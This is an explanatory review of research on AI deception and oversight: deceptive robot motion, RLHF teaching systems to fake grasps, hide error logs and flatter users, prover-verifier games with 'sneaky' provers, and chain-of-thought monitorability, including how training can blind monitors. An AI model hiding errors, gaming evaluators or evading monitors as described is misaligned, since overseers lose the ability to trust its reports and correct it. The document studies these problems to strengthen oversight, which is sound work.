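A robot that can calculate how to make its goal clear can use the same calculation to conceal it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, introduced a model of this, and Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, gave a longer account with seven studies. They kept the legibility formula for the observer's beliefs, but searched for the path that makes the probability of the true goal as low as possible:

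minimise ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

In the earlier example, the robot's possible goals are at (−3, 4) and (3, 4). If it is heading for the goal on the right but first moves one unit to the left, the observer gives that goal a probability of only 23%. The detour lengthens the path from 5 units to 6.66, an increase of 33%, compared with only 9% for the legible step to the right.

The model can also produce a path that makes both goals look equally likely, or one that alternates between suggesting one and the other. In an online test with 313 people, the path that exaggerated towards the wrong goal deceived them most. Most people also exaggerated towards the wrong goal when Dragan and colleagues asked them to design a deceptive path.

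Twelve other people played a game against a real robot. They had to guess which of two bottles it would grab and take that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and then deceptively. Afterwards, people rated it a better opponent but trusted it significantly less, although it had broken no rules. Only seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way. So people may not recognise a deception even after seeing the result.

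In the last study, 51 people each watched six movements and saw the true goal after every guess. The exaggerated path deceived everyone the first time but became much less effective with repetition, and by the sixth movement it deceived people significantly less often than the path that kept both goals looking equally likely. When there are only two possible goals, anyone who notices that a robot always feigns the wrong one can infer its true goal. The robot's motion is then as informative, in the terms of Emmons and colleagues, as an honest robot's.

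People can therefore change how they interpret a signal within a few minutes if they get clear feedback. This helped them when a robot was always misleading. But if an assistant has adjusted its display to how someone reads it, and that person then learns to read it differently, the adjustment could stop fitting.

Another robot deceived people on the first movement, then chose between legible and deceptive motion with equal probability. It deceived people most often over the six rounds, because its legible movements kept them believing it. An honest robot can use the same mathematics to check, before it moves, whether its planned path would accidentally suggest the wrong goal.

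### Deception for the user's benefit

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue that designers already deceive people in useful ways and should study the practice openly. They define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes one of their examples, an early telephone switch that sometimes put callers through to a wrong number when it failed to connect a call properly. Callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again, so they got their call and the telephone company hid a fault.

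The opposing view is that good design is honest. Pacific Standard traces this view to the designer Dieter Rams, who held that a product should not manipulate people with promises it cannot keep. The telephone switch example supports this view, because the false belief made callers blame themselves and protected the company's reputation at least as much as it helped them.

Physical therapy provides a stronger case for deception. A rehabilitation robot can distort what patients see so that they exert more force. In Vice's *If my smartphone was really that smart it would lie to me*, Adar treats this as a clear example of acceptable deception, though he thinks transparency is generally best. The distortion serves the patient's own goal of recovering. But it works by giving the patient a false belief about their effort, whereas the lander's indicator is supposed to give the player a true belief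 about the tilt. An argument for the indicator therefore does not necessarily justify the robot's distortion.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) compares deceptive interfaces with placebos in medicine. A placebo can relieve symptoms, but it prevents the patient from making an informed choice, and patients who find out may stop trusting their doctors. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent. In a 2013 survey, however, 76% of patients thought a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain that it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable.

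The requirement that the doctor be certain matters because the benefits of a deception can be smaller than they first appear. An earlier study found that people were more satisfied with a Twitter feed when it had a slider for choosing how popular the posts should be, even though the slider only shuffled the posts. When Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with 762 people from a random sample of US households, satisfaction rose much less, and only among people who used the slider.

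They conclude that fake controls on social media are rarely ethical. People use a feed for different purposes, so a single deception is unlikely to suit them all, and someone who reads news there could be misled about how popular a source is. They allow exceptions, such as when a platform ignores a request for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. They argue that this person would endorse the deception to protect their own health. But the platform has to guess this unless it asks for permission in advance, and it may also have commercial reasons for choosing what people see.

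Asking people for permission to alter a display doesn't necessarily remove the benefit. Hsu and colleagues point out that placebos can work even when patients know what they are taking. Researchers could test whether this also holds for altered displays by telling half the players in the lander game that the indicator exaggerates, and why, then comparing how level the two groups keep the craft.

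## What goes wrong when the person watching also grades the AI system?

An assistant that shares a person's goals may hide information to help them, but an AI system that learns from a person's grades may hide it to get a better grade.

Suppose a robot hand is hovering in front of a ball, and a person can watch through one of two cameras. The first camera makes the hand appear to hold the ball, so the person becomes 90% sure of a grasp and 10% sure that the hand is hovering. The second camera shows the gap, so the person is certain that the hand is hovering. The robot's software also assigns hovering a probability of 1, so the KL divergence between its estimate and the person's belief is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, with the first camera and zero with the second. ASE would therefore show the second view. But if the person gives a grade of 0.9 after the first view and 0 after the second, a system that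 maximizes the grade would show the first.

### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

A simulated robot learned a similar trick in 2017. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now widely use to train language models. RLHF repeats three steps:

1. A person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
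2. A second program, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that explains the person's choices.
3. The system practises and changes its behaviour to raise its score.

One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time. Another was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen.

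The robot could learn to do this without understanding the camera or the evaluators, because evaluators preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and training strengthened whatever behaviour produced those clips. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier to judge depth.

### Grades based on a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a general analysis of what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. In one example, a software agent installs programs on a computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

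Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 2 points, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2, and not trying 0. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, so the evaluator values an empty log at 0.1 × (−2), or −0.2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
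| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.2 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide its errors. The evaluator could prevent this by assuming that silence means a hidden failure more than half the time, because showing errors would then look better than hiding them.

In what Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the agent's behaviour makes evaluators overestimate its results by more than the best behaviour would, and earns a higher score as a result. They also describe the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, some programs install silently when all goes well. If the evaluator assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent can score higher by printing a long log that nobody wants to read.

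They prove that, in their model, if the same events always produce the same observation, any behaviour RLHF settles on that is not truly the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Evaluators who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves could allow for what it hides, as with the assistant that reported only half of a machine's faults. In practice, training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so evaluators are unlikely to know it that well.

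### A disputed experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators to test for this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the two story experiments, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

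Researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have found the answer in the text it received. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

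Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer language model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the other changes were enough to remove the original decline. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe.

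*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that Wen and colleagues withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the story. A model that can't find the right answer can do little to raise its reward except persuade. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

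The critics accept that the general risk is real and say it has already appeared in production systems. They attribute those cases to training on users' ratings, which they distinguish from training on the judgements of hired evaluators. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

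### When evaluators prefer agreement

Flattery can earn a good grade even from an evaluator who sees the whole answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines how a mild preference for agreement in the grades can become a strong tendency toward sycophancy in the trained model. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief.

RLHF usually limits how far a model can move from its original behaviour. Under the standard formula, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so they add up to one. A larger β pushes the model harder towards high rewards.

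Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and evaluators choose an agreeing answer over a correction 62% of the time. A standard reward model would give the agreeing answer a reward 0.5 higher than the correction. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 41% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 76% of the time, which is more often than the evaluators chose agreement.

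The original model's knowledge provides some protection. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, training with β = 4 would raise this to 7%. The effect is generally small when the original model is confident of the correct answer, because it gives few agreeing answers for training to strengthen.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In this example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the rate at 30%. Developers would still need a way to recognise when the user's belief is false. In the researchers' computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

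### Grading after the outcome

Evaluators may also grade too early. A shopper can be happy with a chatbot's advice, then be disappointed when the product arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an immediate grade depends on what the person expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. They propose simulating the outcome before asking for the grade. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot has no incentive to raise false hopes as long as its answer can't influence the simulation's errors.

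The researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on immediate grades and one on grades given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model played the shopper and gave all the grades. They then tested both versions with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement such as a screen resolution. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price.

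| | Trained on immediate grades | Trained on grades after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned whether the product met the requirement, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. It is easy to simulate whether a television has the right resolution, but it would be much harder to simulate the effects of a subtle flaw in a large program. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

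### Crediting the grade to what the evaluator believed

Another approach changes how the system interprets the grade, without changing what the evaluator sees or when they grade. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose predicting what the evaluator thought had happened and applying the grade to that. If an evaluator praises a hovering hand because they think it is holding the ball, the system should learn that the evaluator values grasping the ball.

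They assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and that each feature has a fixed value to the evaluator. Two sums then use the same values:

- The grade adds up the value of each feature, weighted by how strongly the evaluator *believes* it is present.
- The true worth of the behaviour adds up the value of each feature, weighted by how far it is *actually* present.

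The two camera views show how this works. Let g be the value of grasping and h the value of hovering. The evaluator was 90% sure of a grasp from the first camera and gave a grade of 0.9, and saw only hovering from the second and gave 0. This produces two equations:

- 0.9g + 0.1h = 0.9
- 0g + 1h = 0

The second equation gives h = 0, and the first then gives g = 1, so the system learns that grasping is worth 1 and hovering is worth nothing. A naive learner would credit each grade to what the hand actually did. With only the first grade, it would value hovering at 0.9. If it averaged in the second, it would value hovering at 0.45 and still reward the wrong behaviour.

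### Ambiguity and completeness

Without the second camera, the belief model would not be enough to determine which behaviour is better. The values g = 1 and h = 0 satisfy the first equation, but so do g = 0 and h = 9, which would make hovering the better behaviour. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty about the true worth of behaviour the *ambiguity*. More grades from the same camera would not reduce it, because they would only give the same equation again.

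A belief model is *complete* when no ambiguity remains. One way to ensure this is to have views whose beliefs, when multiples of them are added and subtracted, can produce the features of anything that might actually happen. Here, the belief from the second view already matches real hovering. Subtracting a tenth of it from the belief from the first view leaves 0.9 of a grasp, and dividing by 0.9 gives a whole one. For a language model, the second view might be a record of the commands it ran or its written reasoning.

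The two views don't have to be perfectly clear, but if they are similar, small errors in the grades can change the result a lot. Suppose the second camera had left the evaluator 80% sure of a grasp, and they had given a grade of 0.8. The equations would still give g = 1 and h = 0. But if the evaluator had rounded that grade up to 0.85, the equations would give g = 0.95 and h = 0.45. That error of 0.05 would make hovering, which is worthless, seem worth almost half as much as a grasp.

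The method can even correct an evaluator who missed a serious flaw. In a simplified version of an example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator grades blocks of computer code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator thinks this block is simply valid and gives it 1. That grade sets the value of validity at 1 but leaves the value of vulnerabilities undetermined, so the system could conclude that vulnerabilities are good.

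Now suppose the evaluator spots a vulnerability in another valid block and gives it −2. The system can work out that a vulnerability contributes −3. It can then revise the value of the first block, which the evaluator approved, from 1 to −2. The evaluator had to notice only one vulnerability, but the system had to know that the first block also contained one and that the evaluator had missed it.

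### Models that cover the true one

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real evaluator cares about, or an exact record of what that evaluator believes. In 2024, Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling on simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Belief modelling found the best behaviour in three of four small test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the grades left some ambiguity. They also proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a limited error in the inferred values.

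Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model. A belief model *covers* the true one if it can reproduce every combination of grades and true values that the true model allows. The belief model can use different features, as long as it can express the evaluator's.

For example, a robot's software might treat left and right grasps as separate features, while the evaluator doesn't distinguish them. The software's model covers the evaluator's because adding its two features gives the evaluator's single one, but it has more unknowns. If the first camera leaves the evaluator thinking either side is equally likely, the two grades show only that the values of the two grasps add up to 2. They could be 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, and in this case it is more ambiguous.

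Prior knowledge can remove the extra ambiguity. If the developer knows that the evaluator doesn't care about the side, both values must be 1. Lang and Forré work through a similar case in which a simulated hand has to press a button. The ambiguity disappears once the system assumes that mirrored and rotated scenes have the same value. They prove that if a model covers the true one and has no ambiguity left, it gives the right values even though nobody knows the true model.

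### Building the model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, to find a covering model in practice. Such networks represent their input as long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that weighted sums of these numbers often correspond to concepts people understand. The numbers might therefore be able to express an evaluator's features without anyone having to list those features.

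The proposal needs two versions of the network. One reads the full record of what the AI system did. The other has to represent the same events as the evaluator understood them, including any mistakes. The system would learn from the grades how much weight to give each number in the second version, then apply those weights to the first version to work out how good the behaviour really was.

Lang and Forré consider the second version the most speculative part and suggest three ways to get it:

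- If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, developers could use the same network but show it only what the evaluator saw.
- They could instruct or train the network to think like a typical human evaluator.
- They could use a copy saved earlier in training, when the network was less capable and might have had similar blind spots.

The first option is the simplest. It would suit the robot hand, where the evaluator lacked information about depth, but not a program whose flaws are visible but too subtle for the evaluator to recognise. The second option might change what the network writes without changing how it represents the events internally. With the third, an immature network might make quite different mistakes from a person.

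Lang and Forré prove what would follow if a model covered the evaluator's beliefs, but they leave it to experiments to establish whether anyone can build such a model.

### Changing the display or rereading the grade

ASE uses its user model to improve the display, whereas Lang and Forré use their belief model to interpret feedback better. The white lines OpenAI added to the picture are closer to ASE's approach, because they helped evaluators see where the hand was.

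Even if the system learns correctly from the evaluator's praise by reinterpreting it, the evaluator still believes that the hand grasped the ball. That may be acceptable if the grade is used only for training. It is not acceptable if the same person must decide whether the robot is ready for use or whether to stop it, because they would be relying on a false belief.

The consequences of a wrong model also differ. If ASE's model of how someone reads a display is wrong, that person sees a worse picture but can still draw on other information before acting. If the belief model used to interpret the grades is wrong, it can overvalue some bad behaviour, and training will then push the AI system towards that behaviour.

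## Can an AI system's written reasoning be made readable to its overseers?

Many language models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who grades the model can often read this trace as well as the answer. The overseer can use it as a driver uses a display, but nobody designed it for that purpose. Developers mostly reward the model for reaching the right answer, and it writes whatever helps it get there.

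### Three properties of a trace

Suppose a model has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. Its trace can be good or bad in three ways:

- *Legibility* is whether a reader can follow the trace.
- *Coverage* is whether the trace contains every step needed to reach the answer.
- *Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects what really produced the answer.

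A full derivation in German covers every step but is illegible to someone who reads only English. The sentence "the square root of 25 is 5" is legible but leaves out where the 25 came from. If a model remembered that 3 and 4 go with 5 but wrote out Pythagoras' theorem perfectly, its trace would be legible and complete but not faithful.

A reader can judge legibility and coverage from the text, but judging faithfulness requires knowing what happened inside the model. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure only legibility and coverage in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They have a language model grade each trace from 0 to 4 on both properties, using a written rubric. They grade only traces with correct answers to hard problems, because a model can solve an easy problem without its trace and write the explanation as an afterthought.

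The grader passed some basic tests. Its legibility scores fell sharply when the researchers put traces into code or an invented language, and its coverage scores fell when they deleted steps. It then graded five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All five scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage.

These scores suggest that the reasoning is not gibberish, but they are weaker evidence that it is free of errors. In one example from the rubric, the reasoning derives 5 correctly, rejects it because of an invented law of triangles, calculates 2.92 instead and then answers 5 anyway. It gets full marks on both measures because it includes the necessary steps and a reader can follow them. The scores also exclude wrong answers, which an overseer most needs to catch. The grader was a capable language model, which may not penalize a missing step that would prevent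 a person from following the reasoning.

### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. They first showed why this might be necessary by rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate. The solutions were also longer, which may explain some of this decline, since a long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds even if it is clear.

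The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the "sneaky" role it tried to write incorrect ones that the verifier would accept.

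Kirchner and colleagues then reset both models to their starting points and added the new solutions to the verifier's training examples. They wanted a pair of models in which the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them, while no sneaky prover can get the verifier to accept an incorrect one. They prove that, in an idealised game, such a pair exists exactly when there is an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its rule first and the prover responds as well as it can.

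The reward that worked best prioritised convincing the verifier over being correct. It compared the verifier's score for each solution with the average for that problem. If a helpful prover's solution scored 0.6 above average, the prover gained 0.6 if it was correct and lost 0.6 if it was not. The prover lost 1 for any solution that scored below average, even a correct one. The researchers also tried prioritising correctness, but training went less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

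Over successive rounds, the human checkers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions. The prover was by then much more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than the model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Making the model easier to understand reduces its performance somewhat, just as the robot arm takes a longer path when it moves to reveal its goal.

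The researchers point out that the true tax may be smaller, because their prover used the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it. A model could instead solve the problem in whatever way works best, and a second model could turn the result into a readable proof.

The results also depended on how much computing power the verifier had relative to the prover. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth as much. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With equal power, the prover's answers were accurate but hard to read, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

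In a pilot study with design flaws, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge over the rounds. The game therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. It requires problems with known answers, because the researchers have to label which solutions are correct for the verifier.

### Can a weaker model finish the work?

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures how readable reasoning traces are when models have not been trained to make them readable. The 84,396 traces came from 12 openly available models, each of which attempted 7,033 problems in competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic.

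Three of their measures capture wasted effort. Length is the number of sentences or of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Redundancy is the share of sentences that closely match an earlier one in meaning, measured with a program that represents meaning as a list of numbers. Backtracking is the number of steps that abandon or reverse an approach, counted by another language model.

A trace could score perfectly on all three measures and still be useless. "The answer is 5" is short, with no repetition or changes of direction, but it contains no reasoning to check. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also tested whether a trace helps a weaker reader. They cut each trace off at many points and had a small language model finish the problem from each partial trace.

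For example, suppose they cut the traces of two models at five evenly spaced points, the last being the end of the trace. With model A's traces, the small model answers correctly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. With model B's, it answers correctly 20% of the time at the first four points and 100% at the end. The *transfer score* is the average, which is 60% for A and 36% for B. Both models' complete traces lead the small model to the answer, but A's partial traces are more useful to it.

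A trace that gave away the answer in its first sentence would score 100% on the first score. A second score detects this by measuring how evenly the help is spread. It takes the point at which the small model first succeeds on each trace and calculates the entropy of those points, a measure of how spread out they are, as a percentage of the maximum. On A's traces, the model first succeeds equally often at all five points, so A scores 100%. On B's, it first succeeds at the first point for a fifth of the traces and at the end for the rest, so B scores 31%. Traces that always gave the answer at once would score zero.

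The table ranks the 12 models from 1 (best) to 12 on measures such as trace length and repetition, with shorter and less repetitive traces ranking higher. The models are listed by transfer score.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer | Evenness | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
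| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

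The clearest pattern is that the six models with the shortest traces take the bottom six places for transfer and the top six for evenness. This is partly because half of a long trace contains far more text than half of a short one. OpenReasoning-32B writes 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma-3-12B writes 686. But length does not fully explain the ranking. When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the old one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking also changed little when they left out every partial trace that already contained the answer.

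The evidence that better models write less helpful traces is weaker. Roytburg and colleagues report that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer, and the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks 11th of 12. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third for transfer. The researchers give a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, with a margin of error so narrow that they must have counted many traces from each model. The correlation between the 12 models' ranks in the table is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

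The transfer score also doesn't account for reading time. Someone with time to read 700 tokens could finish a whole trace from Gemma-3-12B or the first eighth of one from OpenReasoning-32B. An overseer with hundreds of traces to check might prefer the shorter trace even though it explains less.

### Do helpful traces make errors easier to catch?

A trace that helps a small model continue may not help it find mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by having small models judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces were natural, taken from problems that most of the 12 models failed. Others were made by a larger model, which inserted an error halfway through a correct trace and carried it to the conclusion, changing as little as possible.

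In maths, monitors did better on traces from models with high transfer scores, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. For the inserted errors, transfer scores had a correlation of 0.90 with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, and 0.84 after adjusting for length. For natural errors, the correlation was 0.87 but fell to 0.48 after the same adjustment.

The differences between models were large, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of errors caught. For inserted errors, F1 was 0.93 with Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces and 0.83 with GPT-OSS-120B's. For natural errors, it was 0.80 with Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's. The models failed on problems of different difficulty, which may explain some of that gap.

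On the logic problems, a high transfer score was again associated with fewer false alarms, but monitors caught no more of the errors. On the science problems, the benefit disappeared after the adjustment for length. A small model can recheck arithmetic but not a chemistry fact it never learned. Even a clear trace helps only a reader who knows enough to use it, just as "piano" helps only someone who knows where the piano is.

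These results are all correlations among 12 models, so they don't show that rewriting a trace to raise its transfer score would help a monitor. No people took part in the study. The researchers also calculated transfer only on problems that all 12 models had solved, about a quarter of the total. These are the easier problems, where Emmons and colleagues would worry that the trace was an afterthought.

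The two studies also got different results for GPT-OSS-120B. Its traces scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage with the capable grader, but ranked second to last with the small readers. The studies used different problems, but a likely reason for the difference is that a strong reader can fill in skipped steps without noticing. A trace's readability depends on the reader, so a developer needs something like ASE's user model to predict whether a particular overseer will understand it.

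### What laboratories found in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the reasoning of some of its new models was harder to read. In June, the *Claude Fable 5* system card, a report on pre-release tests, described Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes the Sonnet 5 system card, which reports some increase in illegible thinking. Little of this thinking was impossible to understand, but the model sometimes compressed its reasoning so much that it was hard to follow.

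The trend has been uneven. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers about 4,100 test sessions per model, judged by Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 had slightly more illegible thinking than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic cautions that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they do not show how much of the reasoning a person would struggle to read. A judge that writes dense reasoning itself may also follow such text more easily than a person would.

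The same card scores "unfaithful thinking", but uses the term unusually. A trace counts as unfaithful if it would surprise someone who had seen only what the model showed the user. The score compares the trace with the model's output, not with the process that produced that output, so a model that left the same motive out of both would look faithful.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds, more encouragingly, that most leading reasoning models are fairly easy to monitor through their traces, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the current scale did not noticeably make monitoring harder. OpenAI measured how well a monitor could use the traces, and a monitor may pick out what it needs from text that a hurried person would find confusing, so these results are consistent with the unintelligible maths solutions of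 2024.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind these results, also identifies a tradeoff. A developer can replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power overall. This differs from the 2024 tradeoff, which lowered accuracy.

### Nothing to compare the reader's belief with

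ASE needs a set of states that both beliefs cover. For the lunar lander, the states are tilt angles, and anyone can check the true angle afterwards. It is much less clear what the states should be for a reasoning trace.

One option is to compare beliefs about the possible answers. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 90% and answer C 10%, but C is correct. A persuasive trace leaves the overseer with the same belief as the model, so the KL divergence is zero. A trace that makes the mistake easy to see leaves the overseer at 30% for B and 70% for C, and the divergence is 0.79. ASE would choose the persuasive trace because its divergence is lower. ASE is meant for cases where the assistant knows better than the person, but an overseer reads a trace partly to find out whether the model does.

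Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by using the correct answer as the reference instead of the model's belief, and the transfer score does the same. This works for maths problems with an answer key, but overseers most need help with questions whose answers they don't know. Without the key, a developer could reward only what convinces the verifier, and that reward has the same weakness as training on approval. Kirchner and colleagues tried such a reward, and the checkers in their pilot study became no better at judging the solutions.

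The other option is to define the states as the ways the model might have reached its answer, such as using a theorem, remembering a result or guessing. Faithfulness concerns these states, but nobody has an agreed list of them or a reliable way to find out which one is true. The text of the trace is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of a trace influenced the answer, then tests whether the text alone shows which steps mattered. The text shows this reasonably well for incorrect answers, but hardly at all for correct ones. An overseer who doesn't yet know whether an answer is correct can't tell which case applies.

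Tools that read a model's internal activity may eventually help overseers check its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such tools on Mythos 5.2. One model examined the internal readings from each test session, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had affected a real choice. The judge found good evidence of this in 43% of sessions, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. An overseer could then check whether the model had mentioned the test in its written reasoning. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words. But the internal readings also need interpretation, and cheema argues that the wording of Anthropic's report leaves even the basic rate unclear.

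### Useful evidence that training could spoil

An incomplete trace can still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) accepts that traces leave out part of a model's reasoning, but argues that they still give some insight into how it thinks and its goals. Training may teach a model to keep an intention to misbehave out of its answers, while the intention still appears in a trace that nobody has graded. Emmons and colleagues also argue that if a model can't solve a hard problem without writing down its steps, a monitor has a chance to see them. OpenAI's results support this view, since monitoring the traces worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and answers in almost every setting.

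Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, and its trace raises an alarm in 60% of those cases and in 1% of the others. An alarm then increases the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to 38%. Without an alarm, the probability falls only to 0.4%, so a clean trace does not rule out misbehaviour. Now suppose the developer trains the model to write traces that readers like, and this reduces the share of misbehaviour cases that raise an alarm from 60% to 5%. An alarm then raises the probability of misbehaviour to only about 5%, even though every trace may be easier to read.

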